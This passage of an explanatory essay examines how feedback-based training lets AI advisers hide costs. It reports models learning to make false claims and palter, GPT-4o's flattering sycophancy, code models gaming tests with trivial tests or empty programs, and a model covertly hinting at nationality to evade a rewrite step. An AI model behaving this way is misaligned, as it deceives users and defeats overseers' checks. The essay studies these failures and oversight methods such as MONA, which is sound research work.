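Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping advisers, one trained on foresight ratings and the other on partial-hindsight ratings. They assigned each of 200 people to one adviser and one of ten shopping scenarios, with ten people for each combination. Participants were told which feature they needed and could ask about that feature, ask about the price or go straight to a decision. The advisers' answers had been prepared in advance.

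After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The regret rate is based on those returns.

| Measure | Foresight-trained adviser | Hindsight-trained adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
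| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either adviser. But people who used the foresight-trained adviser did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing, and their satisfaction dropped by more than a point when they learned the outcome. People who gave the hindsight-trained adviser higher first ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant relationship between first ratings and purchase quality for the foresight-trained adviser.

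Everyone in the same scenario drew on the same prepared answers, so the experiment in effect compares two advisers on only ten shopping problems. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The foresight-trained adviser gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the hindsight-trained adviser in none, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

A separate check supports using a language model as the customer. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of stores, and the majority preferred the same store as the model every time. This is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of only 80%. Majority votes also hide how much individuals disagree, and real preference datasets usually record individual judgments.

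The two kinds of training also had different effects outside the shop. On questions about whether an answer contains made-up information, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after foresight training and 58% after hindsight training. Liang and colleagues report in the version published in July 2026 that hindsight training also helped with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. These are still single decisions about what to buy, and they didn't require anyone to install anything, persuade suppliers to cooperate or make weekly repairs.

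The experiment also provides little evidence about λ, the weight that raters give to a cost they have noticed. Before the outcome, customers relied on the chatbot to tell them whether a television had 8K, so when they rated bad advice highly, it was because they didn't know it was bad. This fits the explanation that raters fail to notice problems. The problem was also usually a missing benefit, and the only cost in the task was the price.

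Collecting ratings after the outcome might help less when raters already know about an implementation cost and discount it. A rater who reads that the food bank's staff spent seven hours on repairs this week still hasn't done the repairs themselves. Reading about the repairs could make the cost more vivid, or the rater could still choose the forecasting system.

### False claims and half-truths

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined how foresight training changed what the chatbots told customers. For the cheapest of the three items in each scenario, the researchers varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. When the item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterward. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, such claims rose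 from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The second situation is closer to that of a model writing a plan, which usually doesn't know how often the food bank's suppliers change their file formats. If confident good news earns higher ratings, a model could learn to write that the data feeds are stable, and a rater couldn't tell that this was a guess.

Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Their example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A plan that accurately lists ten saved hours but omits seven hours of repairs misleads in much the same way. Before the training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's true utility, holding three other faults constant. Afterward, the associated drop was 0.89, larger than the drop for unsupported claims (0.53).

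These last figures are correlations, and they depend on a language model's labels for which answers were misleading. When the researchers asked people to label such answers, they barely agreed with one another, although the model's labels usually matched the majority's. The four faults that the researchers tracked became 27% to 58% more frequent in the shopping task, but only about 8% to 10% more frequent in a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios. Misleading customers seems to have been unusually easy to learn in the shopping task, perhaps because every rating there depended on a fact that the customer couldn't check.

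### Does an inaccurate simulator help?

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help in RLHS even when they are wrong. Their reason is that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has nothing to gain by trying to manipulate them. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same small model they were training as the adviser. True utility after reward-model training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, while training on foresight ratings gave −0.71.

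This supports the claim, but the simulator's task was easy. It had to say whether a particular television had a particular feature, which the scenario already specified. In the January 2025 version of *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues wrote that customers received "ground truth information about the outcome". The later version reports the same scores but calls the outcomes simulated. In either case, the large simulator's results don't show what happens when somebody has to predict a year of maintenance.

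A chatbot can also exploit the simulator's errors by recommending plans the simulator overrates, even though it can't persuade the simulator to produce a better outcome. Suppose the simulator gets the food bank's savings right but leaves out upkeep. The forecasting system then seems five hours a week better than the spreadsheet, and even a rater with λ = 1 chooses it 99% of the time. A rater who knows the true upkeep but gives it half its weight chooses it 88% of the time, so an incomplete simulation can be worse than none.

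Random errors in the simulator do less damage than consistent ones, as they do in raters' own judgments. Suppose the simulator shows either four or ten hours of weekly repairs for the forecasting system, with equal probability, when the true figure is seven. A rater with λ = 1 would choose the forecasting system about 45% of the time, so the spreadsheet would still be chosen slightly more often. But if the simulator always leaves out maintenance, training does not discourage the adviser from proposing plans that need a lot of it.

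One failure in the shopping experiment shows this. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had the racks, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The adviser trained on partial hindsight said only option A met the requirement, so the customer bought it and scored 0.81 instead of 1. With partial hindsight, the customer would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable but wouldn't have learned that option B was cheaper. Liang and colleagues concede that training on partial hindsight may still encourage an adviser to conceal prices. Full hindsight also covers the alternatives, which may be why it did slightly better in the simulations.

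The method is also harder to apply to a real plan. The theory requires the simulator's view of the world to be independent of the advice, and Liang and colleagues suggest achieving this by not showing the conversation to the simulator. That works for a television because the simulator only needs to know which one the customer bought, but nobody can simulate a plan without knowing what it contains. If the plan leaves out the repairs, a language model that reads it may leave them out of the simulated year too. The adviser's wording would then influence the outcome that raters see, which the method is supposed to prevent. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the simulator a bare list of the plan's actions and separate facts about the food bank's suppliers, but someone would have to collect those facts.

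#### Late costs and rare costs

A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two courses of action over N periods gets closer to the true long-run difference as N grows. The error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one period. The bound shrinks exponentially, but that can still be slow. If a period is a week and γ is 0.99, everything after the first simulated year still carries 59% of the total weight, and everything after five years carries 7%. If the food bank's suppliers first change their formats in the second month, a four-week simulation would show the forecasting system saving ten hours a week and the spreadsheet four, with no sign of trouble.

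Rare failures can mislead raters even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose one plan saves six hours a year more than another but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that takes a hundred hours to clean up. The riskier plan is four hours a year worse on average. A rater who sees one simulated year of each plan will see no failure nine times out of ten, and will then nearly always prefer the riskier plan. In the tenth case they will strongly prefer the safer plan, but a preference pair records only which plan won. The riskier plan therefore wins about 90% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on them would score it about two points higher.

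Collecting more comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. The rater needs to see many possible years at once, or an average over them, before choosing. The shopping task didn't have this problem because whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on chance.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, a few months after the first version of *RLHS* appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users had rated the new version well, but it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI had to withdraw it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own training choices and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

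The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), gives more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

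This can happen without any single signal changing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. The candid answer scores half a point higher overall if thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer scores a quarter of a point higher if they make up 50%. OpenAI hasn't said what its real weights were, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

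It's also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs data before. The second account describes it as an additional signal, while the first says in general terms that OpenAI teaches its models using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood that this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

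#### What the tests missed

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the checks required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

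The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to improve its thumbs ratings. If users like flattery when they rate an answer, they will probably like it in a trial too. Similarly, in the RLHS experiment, people's first ratings of a misleading adviser and an honest one were almost identical. The expert testers' unease was more independent evidence because they were comparing the model's behavior with OpenAI's written principles.

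By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

#### Praise for bad business plans

The best-known example from those few days was a business plan, described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. A Reddit user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold", and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

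This example isn't enough to conclude that ChatGPT had learned to ignore costs, although it appears to ignore them here. It did mention one cost, the investment, and its bigger error was probably overestimating the benefit, since hardly anyone would buy the product. The plan was also the user's own, so the praise may have been flattery, whereas a food bank that asks for help with its stock hasn't proposed a plan for the model to praise. People also share the most absurd answers they get, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a few screenshots aren't enough to estimate how often it misjudged ordinary plans.

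It is also unclear whether the update caused all such advice. The news site Futurism reports that ChatGPT urged one user not to quit their job for a bad business idea, and that in the site's own tests it called a service that peels other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!" A proper test would have given the versions from before and after the update the same plans, with known costs, and compared their cost estimates, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in its accounts.

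OpenAI put users' quick ratings into the reward of a widely used model. Users liked the resulting model in a trial, but it was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The incident doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings, because OpenAI made the other changes at the same time.

#### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of each update. It also said it would revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

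That last change would move ChatGPT's training partway from foresight ratings to hindsight ratings, using real outcomes instead of simulated ones. How much it would help with implementation costs depends on what OpenAI asks and when. A food bank manager may still be using ChatGPT happily after three months even though the forecasting system it recommended breaks every week, and may blame the suppliers for the failures. The rating would include the repairs only if someone asked about that particular plan after the system had been running for a while, and the manager connected the lost hours to ChatGPT's advice.

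## Ways to make costs count in oversight

Developers can stop raters from overlooking a plan's costs by showing them simulated outcomes. They can also make people question a plan before approving it, ask for a separate score on cost, have an overseer approve an AI agent's work one step at a time, or reward measured or predicted results.

### Questions that interrupt a reviewer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they go on, such as a checklist that a doctor must complete before accepting a diagnosis. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI plans with 214 people from the UK and the US. Each person reviewed five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans: one had a wrong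 step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, either by choosing from a list or writing their own. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if they accepted work with a planted error.

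The assumptions group was the least overreliant and the what-if group the most, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the result doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order of the groups in the raw results. It puts accuracy lowest in the assumptions group, at 33%, compared with 52% for people who saw no question and 58% for the what-if group. It also puts accuracy higher on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, again the opposite of the raw results. The most likely explanation is that these percentages are really error rates, and Ghosh and colleagues seem to interpret them that way in one passage. If so, asking about assumptions reduced the error rate from 52% to 33%.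 Even then, the evidence is mixed, because one test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.002 and another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives 0.33.

Overall mental workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, though people found the assumptions question less demanding than the two exercises together. They rated the combination most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the what-if exercise "more mental work than I expected". When asked about assumptions, another realized that the plan relied on information nobody had supplied.

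The what-if question did surprisingly badly, given that asking what happens when a step fails seems a natural way to discover repair costs. Perhaps people chose a sound step and then reasoned carefully about the wrong part of the plan. They also couldn't choose a step that was missing. The assumptions question has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions. If a model doesn't predict that the food bank's suppliers will change their file formats, it probably won't list "the formats will stay the same" as an option.

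These questions can help reviewers notice a cost, but they would do little to help a rater who notices it and still underweights it. The planted errors were also only loosely related to implementation cost. The irrelevant steps come closest because they are wasted work, but the researchers didn't compare the types of error.

#### Developers who approve plans they don't understand

Before changing any code, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can write a plan for a developer to approve. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review such plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result later.

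That can be a sensible way to save time. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. But another said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment, and a third had become so used to confirmation requests that they pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter". Careful reading doesn't always help. One plan relied on a connection that the company's network didn't allow, and the only record of this restriction was deep in another team's wiki.

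The researchers then built a tool, Waypoint, that makes an agent list its assumptions and say whether each one rests on code it has inspected, an outside source, a test it will run later or nothing. The agent also lists what it couldn't inspect, which alternatives it rejected and how to check that each stage is finished. Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with their agent's ordinary planning mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times with the ordinary mode, and they corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times with Waypoint and 7 times with the ordinary mode.

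Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. If a missed problem typically wastes 30 minutes, as in the deployment example, the extra ten minutes are worthwhile when they prevent such a problem in at least one in three plans. They would never be worthwhile for a change that takes five minutes to undo.

Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. With 16 people and three questions per quiz, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, a tool like this could make reviewers more confident without helping them understand what they are approving.

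Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans. Every resulting program passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan, so the tests can't show which plans were better. One program from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. The agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 they had added to ordinary ones. The Waypoint programs also came with more than twice as many new tests, which may make later changes safer, but nobody maintained either set of programs.

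### A separate score for cost

When raters give one overall verdict, they decide how much cost matters, but if they score benefit and cost separately, the developer can choose the weight. If raters estimate the food bank's savings and upkeep correctly, the developer can set λ, the weight on cost, to 1, and the spreadsheet will score higher even if every rater would have chosen the forecasting system. The estimates need to be in hours or money, because ratings of 4 out of 5 for benefit and 2 out of 5 for cost don't show how many hours of work the benefit is worth.

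This corrects underweighting but not mistaken estimates. If raters think both plans need half their true upkeep, the forecasting system still wins.

#### Research plans trained on rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, included cost among the criteria for training a model to write research plans. They used language models to extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of several thousand published papers. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the requirements, which the model being trained couldn't see.

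The grader also checked seven general guidelines, including "cost and effort efficient". A requirement counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. An extravagant experiment should therefore have earned no credit for the requirement it addressed. The reward was the share of requirements satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

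| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan (%) |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4 |
| Sound experiments | 72.5 |
| More useful overall | 70.0 |
| Clear to execute | 43.7 |
| Feasible, without needless steps or complexity | 36.4 |

Training made the plans more complicated, though the experts thought they were better overall. The grader didn't prevent the added complexity because it was bad at judging implementation costs. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, rated them as less efficient. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have thought the plans were becoming more efficient.

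The experts noticed the added complexity and still preferred the trained model's plans overall. This is consistent with underweighting implementation costs, but they may instead have thought that more rigorous experiments were worth the extra work. They had a reason to consider effort, because the overall rating was for how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student who had to carry it out.

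Goel and colleagues didn't carry out any of the plans, so nobody knows whether the trained model's plans would have produced better research or how many more hours they would have taken. The researchers suggest that scientists can remove unnecessary steps themselves, but recognizing those steps takes work, which is also an implementation cost.

#### Separate scores for code

Some qualities of code are easier to measure than the feasibility of a research plan. The *Themis* (2026) benchmark tests multi-criteria reward models for code separately on correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability, in eight programming languages. Its test pairs come from 13 datasets, ranging from human-labeled code changes to measurements of running programs. Running a program can show how much memory it uses, but not how long someone new to the code will need to understand it, so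 maintainability scores usually depend on someone's opinion or on a proxy such as coding style.

Proxies can fail badly when developers use them as rewards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. In one of them, a project called REAL, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, because a program with no code has no faults to find. Methods that avoided this also rewarded correctness. Likewise, if a developer rewarded plans only for low upkeep, the best answer to the food bank would be to do nothing. If the reward also counts benefits, doing nothing scores 0 and the spreadsheet scores 4.

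Adding a reward for correctness doesn't make the quality score more accurate. Kadam tested ten techniques on four models and gave each technique the same number of model calls. In one, a model repeatedly revised its code to remove faults found by automatic analyzers. The simplest alternative was to write four programs and keep the one that did best on tests and the analyzers. Repeated revision left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines than this alternative. But an AI judge, whose ratings agreed fairly well with people's, rated the revised code as less readable and maintainable for all four models. People who rated a sample of the programs saw no clear difference.

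When the models had a single attempt, instructing them to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems per thousand lines for all four. Kadam got better results by training two of the models with a reward for code that passed its tests and had no analyzer findings. The trained models produced 6.3 and 6.7 fewer problems per thousand lines than the four-program alternative, without a clear loss of correctness on recent programming contests. But the AI judge's ratings hardly changed, so it's uncertain how much of the improvement a maintainer would notice.

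### Approval one step at a time

An AI agent that works in several steps can make its later work look good by what it does earlier. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is a training method meant to prevent this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it as a change to what the agent learns to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for its immediate reward, r(0), and for the discounted rewards that follow, as in the formula for hindsight value. MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

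value of an action = r(0) + approval

At each step, the agent acts and the overseer predicts how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training then makes highly approved actions more likely. Rewards from later steps don't affect the credit for earlier ones. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another if the program passed those tests. For example, if the task is to recognize prime numbers and every test uses a prime, the tests can all be correct even though a program that always answers "yes" would pass them.

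With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor programs that passed them. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both models received the same feedback at each step, and the only difference was whether a reward for the program could also reinforce the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each kind of training ten times. They had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial.

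MONA could prevent one kind of unnecessary upkeep. Suppose an agent builds the food bank's stock system and then earns a reward for every fault it repairs. Ordinary training could teach it to build a fragile system, because more faults mean more rewards. With MONA, the repair rewards don't affect how it learns to build the system.

However, the choice of system then depends entirely on what the overseer expects. An overseer who thinks the forecasting system needs two hours of upkeep a week will expect it to save a net eight hours, compared with four for the spreadsheet. The agent will learn to build the forecasting system, and the time later spent on repairs won't affect its training. Ordinary training on the hours actually saved could teach the agent that the spreadsheet is better. MONA deliberately excludes that information because an agent that learns from outcomes can also learn to manipulate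 them.

The researchers tested how accurate an overseer's foresight has to be in a simple grid world, where an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent behaved as intended less consistently. The researchers could still get good behavior by letting the agent consider a few more steps of future reward. Because the errors were random, the test doesn't cover an overseer who underestimates upkeep every time.

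MONA also doesn't help when a model writes a whole plan in one answer. There are no later steps to exploit, so the method amounts to training on ordinary foresight ratings. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't stop a model from flattering users in a single response, and the same should apply to a model that leaves upkeep out of its plan.

#### Giving the overseer more foresight

MONA lets an overseer put more effort into each judgment. Training can wait for approval, so the approval can come from a prediction market or a whole research project. The overseer of the food bank's agent could ask somebody who has run a similar system how often it broke. The overseer should also be able to use records of other organizations' projects, because the agent can't influence them.

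The overseer should avoid basing approval on what happened after the agent's own action. In another of the experiments, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second step accepted or rejected the loan. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. When approval of the rewriting depended on what a separate, frozen model then decided, the first model learned to hint at nationality by describing some applicants more negatively than others.

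For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues are wary of training on hindsight ratings. They accept that simulated outcomes may reduce flattery in a single answer, but worry that an agent working over many steps will learn to exploit them. A rater's ignorance of upkeep seems the bigger problem for a plan that people will carry out over a year, while manipulation may be the bigger problem when an agent can alter its own tests or records. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

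An overseer can also be too pessimistic. An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see, including one that looks laborious but needs hardly any upkeep.

### Rewarding results

If judgments made in advance are unreliable, a developer can base the reward on what happens when somebody tries the plan. This is easiest in AI research, where a program can run many experiments and measure the results. Developers can also train a model on past results to predict new ones.

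#### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether people and models can tell which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers, trained a language model on 6,000 pairs, let it look up related work, and tested it on another 1,585 pairs. On ideas from natural language processing, the model chose correctly 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin. On the full test set it reached 77%, while OpenAI's o3, which had access to the same related work but no special training, did no better than guessing.

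The trained model was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI system. Suppose its accuracy doesn't depend on how much better one idea in a pair is than the other. Picking at random gets halfway from the worse idea to the better one on average. A predictor that is right 63.6% of the time would achieve 27% of the remaining gain, and one that is right 77% of the time would achieve 54%. Even the weaker predictor could save a laboratory a lot of time if the alternative is to spend a hundred hours on each idea.

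*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a larger collection of 11,488 pairs. Training raised a small model's accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the untrained model may have struggled with the task's format as well as with judging ideas.

These predictors estimate benefits much better than costs. They learn which method scored higher, but not how many hours each method took or how hard it was to maintain. The training data also omit some of the most expensive ideas, because a team that abandons a project for needing too many native speakers or too much computing power usually has no benchmark result to publish.

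#### Training on ideas that a program has tried

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns research ideas into code and runs the code, so that a model can learn from the results. The ideas were for the initial training of a language model and its later fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one, because the models increasingly proposed the same simple ideas.

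*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the reward rules for what appears to be the same experiment. For fine-tuning, the reward was the trained model's accuracy on a validation set. For initial training, it was 1 divided by the loss, a measure of prediction error. An idea whose code failed to run scored 0.

These rules may help explain why simple ideas won. Suppose an ambitious idea reaches 60% accuracy when it works, but its code fails 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.42, while a simple idea that always works and reaches 50% earns 0.50. In the other task, reducing the loss from 3.3 to 3.2 would raise the reward by only about 0.01, while a failed run would lose the entire reward of about 0.3. A model can therefore gain more by avoiding ideas that are hard to code than by looking for better ones.

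So this training did make one implementation cost count, perhaps too much. A bug that a researcher could fix in an hour has the same effect on the reward as an idea that can never work. An idea that runs the first time gets no penalty for being hard to understand or expensive to use afterward.

#### Delay, expense and blame

The experiments also required a lot of hardware. One batch of fine-tuning ideas ran on 256 graphics processors at once, and a batch of initial-training ideas needed 1,024, eight per idea. Running them was still far quicker than the Stanford study, in which people spent months carrying out 43 ideas. But a program can't persuade six suppliers to share their data, and more processors wouldn't shorten a year of upkeep.

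For software, a developer can get an early, partial measure of upkeep by simulating later change requests. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of the runs. Instructions about quality made the first version cleaner but didn't slow the decline. A developer could reward programs that remain easy to extend after ten such changes, which measures upkeep much more directly than counting style faults. The result would still depend on whether the artificial requests resemble those of real users.

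Results are also hard to attribute. When an automated system fails to code an idea, the idea scores zero even if the system was at fault. Similarly, if food bank staff spend seven hours a week on repairs, the cause could be the plan, a careless installation or an unusually disorganized supplier. Trying each plan at several food banks would help separate these causes, but it would multiply the expense.

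People or models can improve a measured result without improving the real one. If the food bank counts only the hours of paid staff, a plan that leaves repairs to volunteers will seem to need no upkeep. Stopping the count too early hides late costs, as a short simulation does. These errors are harder to fix than a rater's mistake, because a measured figure seems objective and people may stop asking what it leaves out.

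One compromise is to use predictions of a plan's results as the overseer's approval in MONA. Forecasters could learn from past projects, including what they cost to run, and judge each new plan before anyone carries it out. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this option and warn that forecasters may predict the wrong thing. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hints about nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so encourage the model to keep hinting. For the food bank, forecasters who predict the manager's satisfaction could favor the plan with the most cheerful description. They would instead have to predict the hours staff will spend on repairs, and someone would have to record those hours to find out which forecasters are accurate.
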